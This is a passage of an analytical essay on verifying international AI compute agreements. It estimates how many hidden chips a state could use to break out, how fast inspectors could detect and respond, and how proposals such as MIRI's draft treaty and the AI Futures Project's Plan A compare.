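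Both cases can be right, because a recipe exists only for a model that somebody has already made. If lawful development continues, a cheater can catch up by copying, so the research requirement gives little protection. Under a halt, a cheater who wants to pass the frontier would have to do original research, which takes far more compute and staff. But leading companies hold unreleased models stronger than their public ones, including some at Anthropic that METR took into account. If a halt fixed the permitted level at the public frontier, the recipes for going beyond it would already exist. A state that stole one could pass that level without a large research programme, so the parties could safely raise their limit on hidden chips only if those companies kept their recipes secure.

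## Breakout calculations for chips hidden and kept idle

A secret research programme has to run its chips, which takes electricity and staff. A state could instead leave hidden chips switched off until the agreement fails. Idle chips draw no power and give off no heat, so satellite searches and power meters would not detect them. But the state gives up the computation they could have done, which for 100,000 H100-equivalents over three years at 40% utilisation is about 3.8×10^27 FLOP.

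Inspectors would have to use records and visits to look for such a stockpile. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of the equipment needed to build and run data centres, and checking that declared chip stores are not secretly operating as data centres. Scher and Thiergart think that within a year inspectors could be counting the chips in declared data centres by their unique identifiers. Once the counting began, a state would find it hard to take chips from those sites, so it would probably have to build up its stockpile beforehand.

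### Breakout time

Breakout means abandoning an agreement, openly or secretly, in a rush to the forbidden capability before others can respond. For compute, breakout time runs from the decision to use the chips until the training run is finished:

breakout time = preparation time + training FLOP / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

A training run of 10^27 FLOP is twice the size of Grok 4's. At 40% utilisation it takes about 29 million chip-days, or 290 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents and 29 days on a million. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that roughly 20,000 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in two years. The formula gives four years for that many chips, so Parshall's figure implies about twice the output per chip, which 8-bit arithmetic could provide.

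Preparation includes installing the chips, supplying power and cooling, and finding faults. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis is one of the fastest large builds on record. In 2024, xAI converted a disused factory and had 100,000 H100s working in 122 days, after being told to expect 24 months. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips, said that training began 19 days after the first rack of machines arrived. Adding another 100,000 chips took 92 days. A state with an empty building might therefore need four months, and one with power, cooling and cabling already in place might need three weeks.

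These preparation times are optimistic for a state breaking out of an agreement, because xAI had new chips and its suppliers' help and did not need to hide the project. Power could also cause a long delay. Parshall estimates that an H100 needs about 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, so 100,000 of them would need 160 megawatts.

| Stored H100-equivalents | 10^26 FLOP, prepared site | 10^27 FLOP, prepared site | 10^27 FLOP, empty building |
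|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 164 days | 4.0 years | 4.3 years |
| 100,000 | 48 days | 308 days | 411 days |
| 280,000 | 29 days | 122 days | 225 days |
| 1 million | 22 days | 48 days | 151 days |

With 280,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes only 10 days once training starts, so preparation takes up most of the breakout time. Increasing the stockpile to a million chips saves only a week. If a run this small is dangerous, inspectors can lengthen breakout more by finding prepared sites than by reducing a large stockpile. Baker and colleagues note that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, and that records from the suppliers of those components could help reveal hidden sites.

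### How a stockpile ages

A stored chip keeps its speed, but its owner's rivals can buy better ones. Parshall estimates that computing power per dollar is currently improving 1.37-fold a year. Under a strict treaty of the kind MIRI proposes, he assumes that chips improve 6% a year and training methods 50% a year. The stockpile also becomes a smaller share of the world's compute as other countries add chips. In 2025, Dean forecast that the world's compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027.

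The table extends these rates to five years. The last column assumes that the state receives every improvement in methods at the treaty rate.

| Years in storage | Value against new chips, current pace | Value against new chips, strict treaty | Share of world compute, relative to the start | Days for 100,000 chips to match today's 10^27 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 290 |
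| 1 | 73% | 94% | 44% | 193 |
| 3 | 39% | 84% | 9% | 86 |
| 5 | 21% | 75% | 2% | 38 |

Whether a stockpile gains or loses value therefore depends on what the state wants from it. If lawful development continues and the state wants to overtake others, a five-year-old stockpile is nearly worthless. Under a halt, the same chips become more dangerous each year as methods improve. Idle chips also avoid most of the wear that would shrink a stock in constant use.

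### Seizing the monitored chips

The main argument against worrying about stockpiles is that a state abandoning an agreement would also have the monitored chips on its own soil. It could expel the inspectors and use those chips, which would already be installed and working, for the forbidden run.

China owns 10% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's ownership data, or about 2 million, which could perform 10^27 FLOP in 14 days at 40% utilisation. Adding 280,000 hidden chips, the most that a state might hide today, would shorten the run by less than two days. The United States, with 72% of the world's compute, could theoretically finish in two days without hidden chips, although the real run would probably take longer because some training steps must happen in sequence.

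Seizing the monitored chips would alert the other side immediately, whereas a state might run a hidden stockpile for months before anyone noticed. But in an open breakout, a hidden stockpile matters mainly if the state can't use the monitored chips, either because its rival can disable or destroy them or because they are in another country.

Switching off the monitored chips would not be enough, because a state could reconnect chips on its own soil, perhaps within days. Switching them off would also end the economic benefits of running AI models, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres, chips or chip production. It also warns that breakout could be very quick, even with limited compute, if AI systems that can automate AI research already existed. Countries might then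 have to delete those systems, which appears difficult to verify.

The more declared chips an agreement removes, the greater the advantage a hidden stock gives. If two states destroyed every chip they had declared, but one had hidden 100,000 others, that state would have a monopoly. Such an agreement would need much stricter searches for hidden chips than one that left millions of working chips in each country.

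### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project proposes a way to make monitored chips unavailable in a breakout. Its Plan A slows the improvement of AI methods but lets countries keep building data centres, so if the agreement collapsed, everyone could race much faster than before the agreement. To prevent this, the plan would make each country's new chips easy for the other to eliminate, which the group calls mutually assured compute destruction.

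Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, describes two mechanisms in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Chips could be designed to stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. Countries could also build their new data centres within the rival's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If a rival tried to capture a site, Kokotajlo expects the operators would destroy their own chips first. He hopes such an attempt would be less likely to start a war if the sites were far from either country's cities.

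The plan would let countries keep some declared compute in "cold storage", safe from the threat of destruction, with China holding 8% of it, according to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought. If cold storage equalled the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents that the AI Futures Project expects before the deal, China would keep about 16 million. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a hidden Chinese stock is 1.5 million, which would shorten a Chinese training run by less than a tenth. Hidden chips would matter far more if the agreement abolished cold storage.

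### The "dry tinder" objection

Davidson compares the new data centres to dry tinder because, if the agreement failed, they would fuel an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. He calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and assumes that each tenfold increase speeds up the explosion fivefold. A year of progress would then take about two weeks in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. Developers would also have published methods that the agreement forbade them to use, and a cheater could adopt these at once.

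The AI Futures Project's estimate of the effect of compute is similar. Larsen gives a sixfold slowdown for a tenfold reduction in compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Over that range, a 100-fold increase would compress a year of progress into 6 to 30 days. A commenter on the forum version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available. This makes the estimate of a single day hard to believe, but even a month would leave governments little time to react.

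Davidson doubts that mutual destruction would work this quickly. If detection were delayed by a few days, a cheater might finish, or copy its model elsewhere before losing its data centres. The cheater might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend the sites.

Davidson is most concerned that the rival would choose not to act. Fear of retaliation discourages a first strike in nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage a government from punishing a violation, because that government would lose its own data centres in return. He adds that it would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry to stop the cheater from rebuilding, at enormous cost to both economies.

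Kokotajlo replies that the cost is intentional. He wants governments to destroy compute only to prevent something they fear more, and not to use the threat in trade disputes. He expects published, real-time research logs to reveal violations faster than periodic audits would. He concedes that governments might hold back because they think a project is probably safe, and turn out to be wrong, but he considers even that better than the current race.

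Davidson leans towards the alternative of stopping data centre construction and letting methods improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this very reasonable, and Larsen writes that limiting compute would be easier to enforce. The group preferred its own version partly because governments can destroy chips but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. Extra compute could also make it practical to use AI designs that are safer but less efficient.

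Davidson's alternative would make hidden chips more important. If lawful compute grew 100-fold, a hidden stock's share of the world total would fall from 0.75% to less than 0.01%. If lawful compute stopped growing, the share would stay at 0.75%, and the cheater could still benefit from leaked methods. To limit that benefit, Davidson suggests favouring methods that work well only in large projects or on hardware that covert projects lack. The parties would therefore have to weigh the danger of a fast race using declared chips against the danger of a slower one using hidden chips.

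### Detection and response times

A stockpile is harmless if the rival can detect it and respond in less time than breakout takes. If the site is already prepared and a dangerous run takes 10^27 FLOP, the rival would have about ten months to find and stop 100,000 chips, four months for 280,000 and seven weeks for a million. If 10^26 FLOP were enough, it would have seven weeks for 100,000 chips and four weeks for 280,000.

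Chips are easier to detect once they are running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors could locate large data centres in days or weeks. According to Parshall, only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to disguise 20,000 running H100s, assuming a site must use at least five times as much power as the chips it hides. Chips scattered among many businesses would be harder to find. In many of Parshall's scenarios, inspectors would need around 30,000 visits, about as many as the US workplace-safety agency makes in a year, so detection could take months.

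Response time depends on how governments make decisions as well as on technology. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for describing how countries could see and destroy each other's compute without explaining how they would make decisions. If detection took one month and a response took two, the parties could tolerate a stockpile of about 400,000 chips if a dangerous run takes 10^27 FLOP, or 41,000 if it takes 10^26. If the two steps together took six months, the limits would fall to 180,000 and 18,000.

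These limits would shrink as an agreement aged. If methods improved by 50% a year, then after three years a three-month response would be fast enough for only 120,000 or 12,000 chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a similar effect for a country whose compute keeps growing during a pause. In his example, a country six months behind a halted leader would at first need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need less than six. He calculates that the agreement stops being worthwhile after 19 months, when deterring a breakout requires more monitoring than the parties would be willing to pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 32 months. These dates depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they are more useful for illustrating the effect than for predicting when a real agreement would fail.

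If a state had stolen a forbidden model and needed no training run, its breakout time would be only the roughly three weeks needed to prepare the chips, perhaps less for a small stock. Even a rival able to respond within a month would be too late.

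## Scenario models and draft treaties compared

Few writers on AI agreements estimate how many hidden chips would matter, but several propose limits on the size of training runs, which can be converted into numbers of chips. At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 3.5×10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so reaching a limit of 10^24 FLOP in that time would take about 290 chips.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the lowest limits. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would separately limit post-training to 10^23. Among the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, Al Ramiah and colleagues set the limit at 10^25, while Miotti and colleagues and the physicist Anthony Aguirre set it at 10^27.

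| Limit | FLOP | H100-equivalents for 100 days | H100-equivalents for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, runs that need approval | 10^22 | 3 | 1 |
| MIRI's draft, post-training | 10^23 | 29 | 8 |
| MIRI's draft, new training | 10^24 | 290 | 79 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 2,900 | 790 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | 290,000 | 79,000 |

Reinforcement learning might achieve only 10% utilisation, in which case 10^23 FLOP would take about 120 chips for 100 days. This amount of compute is roughly twice that estimated for DeepSeek-R1's post-training, but less than a quarter of what Thomson Reuters and Imperial College reported for their legal model.

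A state might gain nothing by breaking one of these limits. With 290 hidden chips, it could exceed MIRI's limit in 100 days, but the resulting model would probably be weaker than the best ones anyone can download. The drafters set the legal limit well below the level they fear. To work out how many hidden chips would give a state a meaningful advantage, the parties also need to know how wide that margin is and how quickly it shrinks.

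### MIRI's reasons for a low limit

MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence until people learn how to build it safely, which could take decades. It considers even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and says it is unclear how far today's most advanced AI is from superintelligence, which makes a wide safety margin a natural precaution. MIRI also wants people to keep using existing AI, so its draft restricts training new models much more tightly than running finished ones.

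The benefit of the margin is time. Suppose, for illustration, that a forbidden capability takes 10^28 FLOP to train with today's methods. As methods improve, a training run at the legal limit gets closer to that capability each year and eventually reaches it.

| Limit on training | Years until a lawful run suffices, if methods improve 1.5-fold a year | At threefold | At sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
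| 10^24 FLOP | 23 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 17 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Even the lowest limit would not remain effective for decades unless research slowed, so the draft also restricts research. Inspectors could check for forbidden research indirectly. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only approved methods, perhaps from a published list, and a new method in one of these runs would be evidence of it. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors could also interview many of them.

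The draft would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than about 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation they perform 6.4×10^15 FLOP per second and would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so one small cluster is a poor way to break the main limit.

The same 16 chips could break the other limits more easily. They could reach 10^22 FLOP, the level that requires approval, in 18 days. A post-training run of 10^23 FLOP would take six months, or about two years at 10% utilisation. Eighteen linked clusters of this size could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. If the slow connections between them wasted two-thirds of their compute, it would take 54 clusters. Each cluster would comply with the rule on its own, so inspectors would have to discover that they were connected.

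Chips held outside the two main parties matter too. The draft suggests that an American pause alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact binding only the United States and China would probably fail within a couple of years, when the next closest developer caught up. The draft therefore calls for worldwide restrictions, with export controls on states that refuse to join.

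### Limits and the means of enforcing them

Koopmanschap and Barten count the search for hidden chips as successful only if no facility above the agreed threshold remains unknown. By that standard, MIRI's draft would require inspectors to find sites of a few hundred chips, which look like ordinary buildings from outside. The draft combines satellites with sales records, compulsory declarations, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

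Other proposals do much less to find hidden sites. In Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, neither Al Ramiah and colleagues nor Aguirre includes any measure for this purpose. Al Ramiah and colleagues instead emphasise limits on chip production and exports, and Aguirre emphasises registers and controls built into the chips. These measures can keep new chips under supervision, but they don't reveal chips that a state hid before signing. Miotti and colleagues include satellites, aircraft and power monitoring, but no human sources.

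This omission is most serious for the limit of 10^25 FLOP, which a state could break with 2,900 chips. At 10^27 FLOP, a 100-day run would need about 290,000 chips, slightly more than a state could probably hide today. But the same run spread over a year would need only 79,000, so even the loosest limit requires some way of searching for hidden sites.

### The secret project in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 gives a more direct answer because it traces the consequences of a hidden stock of chips. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast of what governments will do. In it, the 2029 agreement delays superintelligence until 2040, from what would have been 2030 according to the project's launch announcement.

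The secret Chinese project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide, roughly half of which are used for AI research and development. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander reports that the group calculated a hidden programme would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Readers have asked why it would take more than ten years to do work that the companies were about to finish in one or two.

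The group's answer is that research slows down sharply when compute is scarce. It treats AI development as one continuous training run, to which each year's compute adds more capability at the efficiency of that year's methods. If a project loses nine-tenths of its compute, it keeps the models it already has but improves them more slowly. It also runs fewer experiments, so its methods improve more slowly. The model's assumptions lead to this formula for the overall slowdown, N:

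N = r^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

Here r is the factor by which research effort falls, and β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If they never become harder, β is 0 and the slowdown equals r. If they become harder very quickly, the slowdown approaches a factor of ten, because the project has to make up for its missing chips with better methods and soon runs out of easy ones. For example, if research effort falls fourfold and β is 1, N is the square root of 40, or 6.3. This is close to the group's median for a tenfold cut, which is sixfold with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

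These figures make a delay of more than a decade plausible. Suppose the leading company in the scenario would have had 25 million chips for research and development, a number chosen for illustration. The secret project has a fiftieth as many. If every tenfold reduction in chips slows progress sixfold, the project takes about 21 years to do a year of the company's work. Using the ends of the group's interval for the slowdown, it takes 8 or 34 years.

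But with 1.5 million chips, the group's median estimate of what China could hide, the same calculation gives about nine years. The reassuring result therefore depends partly on inspectors finding chips after the agreement starts, or on China hiding fewer than expected.

The result also depends on several other assumptions:

- The hidden stock does not grow, because inspectors track every new chip.
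- Lawful developers improve their models mainly by adding compute, so the secret project has few new methods to copy.
- The agreement starts about a year before AI can take over the companies' programming.
- The secret project cannot steal the weights of lawful models or gain much by distilling them.

The assumption about methods is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the plan, which would make all AI research public. The group accepts that a new model design would spread easily, but hopes to steer companies towards improvements that would not, such as large collections of practice tasks and methods that only work in very large runs. If that failed, the secret project would have access to much of the world's research without having to do it.

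Larsen regards theft and distillation as open problems. In the scenario, both governments soon trust their protection against weight theft and let companies resume larger training runs in January 2030. If they did not trust it, he writes, they could stay paused longer, but they would still have to agree eventually on whether theft was possible. He also wants better ways to limit how much a project can gain from distillation.

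### Shorter timelines and a later start

The AI Futures Project now expects AI to progress much faster than in its scenario. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If they are right, an agreement in 2029 would come at least a year after the point it was meant to precede.

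A cheater benefits if the agreement starts late, because less work remains to reach the forbidden capability. Applied to today's world stock, the group's median hidden share is about 150,000 chips. OpenAI used roughly 850,000 for research and development at the end of 2025. By the sixfold rule, a secret project with 150,000 chips would take about four years to do a year of OpenAI's work. If the leading companies were only three months from the forbidden capability when the agreement began, the project would need about one year. Companies have more chips now than in 2025, which would lengthen these times, but stealing a nearly finished model could remove most of the delay.

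An earlier agreement would also leave less time to prepare inspections. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Governments that signed in early 2027 would probably have to begin with a complete pause and cruder checks, but China would have had less time to build up a hidden stock.

The new forecasts also cast doubt on the estimate of a decade. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of this by November 2026 below 4%. They have not settled on an explanation for the error. The sixfold slowdown comes from simulations with the same model, and most of the uncertainty in that figure concerns how fast methods are currently improving. Until the group has revised the model, its estimate for a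 secret project is a weak basis for deciding how many hidden chips to tolerate.

### The effect of everyone else's compute

In AI 2040, 100,000 hidden chips would be a two-thousandth of the world's stock. Lawful developers would be improving their models under a rising ceiling, so a secret model would have to compete with better ones that rivals used openly. Those rivals could also use their far larger fleets for defence, or change course and outpace the secret project within months.

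The same chips would give a much larger advantage if the parties had dismantled their data centres and chip factories. The hidden stock would equal a tenth of the world's lawful chips if a million of those remained. If none remained, rivals would need years to rebuild the industry before they could match the cheater.

One of the scenario's authors thinks dismantling may be as good as Plan A, but he worries about a world in 2040 where governments have spent a decade failing to agree on how to restart AI development and a secret project is a few years from automating AI research. The project has about 100,000 chips and has made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient, so its chips can do the work of 1 to 10 million chips using 2030 methods.

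Dismantling data centres would make violations easier to identify, however. Inspectors would no longer have to find out what each of thousands of lawful sites was doing, because any large site full of working chips would be a violation. A cheater would also have no lawful products to copy, no published results to follow and nowhere to buy replacement parts. A smaller hidden stock of chips would be enough to matter, but it would also be harder to use without being noticed.

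A large lawful fleet does less to protect against a capability that is dangerous regardless of who else has it. If the capability takes 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, 100,000 chips could reach it in a 100-day run after about eight years of 1.5-fold annual improvement in methods, three years of threefold improvement or two years of sixfold improvement. Those times are the same whether the rest of the world has 200 million chips or none. More lawful chips help only if they can be used for defence, which is more plausible against software attacks than against a biological weapon.

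### Working back from a dangerous capability

The parties can also start from the capability they want to prevent and calculate the smallest stock of chips that could produce it before the agreement ends. For a 100-day run at 40% utilisation, the number of chips is:

chips = C / (g^T × 3.5×10^21)

C is the compute the capability would take with today's methods, g is the yearly gain from better methods, and T is the number of years the agreement has to last. The next table sets C to 10^28 FLOP and T to five years. Both values are illustrative, since nobody knows how much compute a decisive capability would take. The last two columns show how long the largest and smallest stocks a state might hide today would take to become sufficient.

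| Yearly gain | Chips needed after five years | Years until 280,000 chips suffice | Years until 20,000 chips suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 million | Never | Never |
| 1.5-fold | 380,000 | 5.8 | 12 |
| Threefold | 12,000 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Sixfold | 370 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

If methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, a state would need more chips than it could probably hide, and satellites would have a good chance of spotting a site that large. At threefold, it would need 12,000 chips, fewer than the lowest estimate of what a state might hide. A single site with that many chips would be close to the limit of satellite detection, and dividing them between several sites would put each one well below it. At sixfold, the state would need only 370 chips, which could fit in an ordinary-looking building, and inspectors would have to depend on records and informants.

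The yearly gain affects the result more than any other input. Raising it from 1.5-fold to sixfold cuts the number of chips needed after five years by a factor of 1,024, while a tenfold error in the danger level changes that number only tenfold. The result is even more sensitive to the yearly gain under a longer agreement. After ten years, 49 chips would be enough with threefold gains, and a twentieth of one chip with sixfold gains. The last figure is absurd, which is a reason not to extend today's rates over a decade.

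The same formula shows how strongly AI 2040 depends on holding back research. For 500,000 chips to remain insufficient for a decade, methods could improve at most about 1.2-fold a year if the danger level were 10^28 FLOP, or 1.9-fold if it were 10^30. The comparison is loose because the group's model covers a whole research programme rather than one training run. But at the threefold annual gain that Epoch AI estimates for pre-training, 500,000 chips would be enough within two years at the lower danger level and within six at the higher.

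A secret programme may need more or fewer chips than the table shows. If it had to run its own experiments and divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, it would need about ten times as many, or 120,000 in the threefold case. If it had a stolen training recipe and could run its chips for a year instead of 100 days, it would need about 3,300 in the same case. It could need fewer still if it could reach the capability by post-training a model it already had.

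### The case against strict limits and against loose ones

Critics of a very low limit can object that it would forbid too much. Protein and DNA models such as ESM3 and Evo 2 took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI's draft makes exceptions for safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but someone would have to decide which biological models count as safe. A university could keep only 16 H100s of its own and would have to use monitored chips for larger projects. More actors would also be able to break a lower limit, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive.

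Another objection, made in *Introducing Plan A*, is political: agreements that achieve nothing for decades tend to collapse. Alexander's examples are the START treaties, which lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. He fears that preventing dangerous training on ordinary academic hardware could require measures that look authoritarian, or a general slowdown of economic progress. On this view, the parties should use the time before such training becomes possible on that hardware, rather than try to prevent it indefinitely.

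Supporters of a low limit can answer that inspectors don't need to catch every small violation. In the illustrative case, a state with 290 hidden chips would need at least eight years to reach the forbidden capability at threefold gains, or five at sixfold. The limit mainly restrains lawful developers, who would otherwise build up the staff, software and tested methods that a cheater needs. A developer that has trained only at 10^24 FLOP would have to scale up 10,000-fold to reach 10^28, and would probably meet many problems on the way, whereas one that lawfully trains at 10^27 would need only a tenfold increase.

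The loose limit of 10^27 FLOP has the opposite weakness, because it would forbid almost nothing developers do now. It is twice the estimated compute of Grok 4 and at least ten times what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a developer could legally reach the illustrative danger level in about two years, and inspecting hidden sites would not prevent it.

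The loose limit is much easier to enforce while it lasts. A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 290 megawatts of H100s, which few organisations could assemble and none could easily hide. The limit wouldn't affect universities or most companies, so governments might accept it sooner. If the danger lies far above 10^27 FLOP, an agreement that starts now may be safer than a stricter one that takes years to negotiate.

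A more permissive agreement can still require extensive surveillance. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that governments would have physical access to nearly everything people did with AI. The plan's guarantee that no records will be kept covers only consumer services on up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work if a much larger share of compute were private. He also argued that most alternatives would involve worse surveillance, and that only an indefinite halt could plausibly involve less.

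The parties could start with a loose limit and lower it on a schedule. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 4×10^24 after five years to keep pace with threefold yearly gains, or to 1.3×10^23 if the gains were sixfold. With sixfold gains, the loosest of these proposals would end up stricter than MIRI's.
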